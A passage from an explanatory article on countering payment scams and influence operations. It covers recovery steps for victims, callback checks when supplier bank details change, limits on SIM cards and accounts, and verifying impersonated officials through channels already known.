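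Anyone who has already paid should call the bank at once, while some of the money might still be recoverable. British victims should also ask for a refund, which only about half do. All victims should be wary of strangers who, like "False Witness", offer to get the money back for a fee.

Firms need the same habit in their payment procedures. When a supplier sends new bank details, an employee should call a number already on file, and a second person should approve the change. Losses to scammers who impersonate suppliers or executives by email nearly tripled in Singapore in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million across 262 cases. The average loss was almost S$219,000, which is enough to justify a five-minute call each time bank details change.

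### Which of these help against influence operations?

Influence operations usually involve no payment from the target, so bank delays and refunds do little against them. Controls on accounts are more useful. If X had required a separate local number for each account and each person could register at most 10 SIM cards, the Malaysian platform's roughly 1,000 X accounts would have needed SIM cards registered to at least 100 people. But operators can rent foreign numbers for a few cents, so a national cap on SIM cards achieves little unless platforms stop accepting those numbers.

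Platforms can also remove linked accounts and fake news sites, and check who is paying for political adverts. Payment records may help investigators when an operator hires influencers or offers money for information, as in the attempt to recruit informants in Syria.

Checking through a known channel works well against impersonation. A school that receives a request from a "government official" can call the ministry, and an activist's contacts can ask him about a strange message through another account they already know is his. Such checks do little against a stranger who complains online about electricity prices, because hardly any reader will check whether that person exists, and the complaint may influence them anyway.
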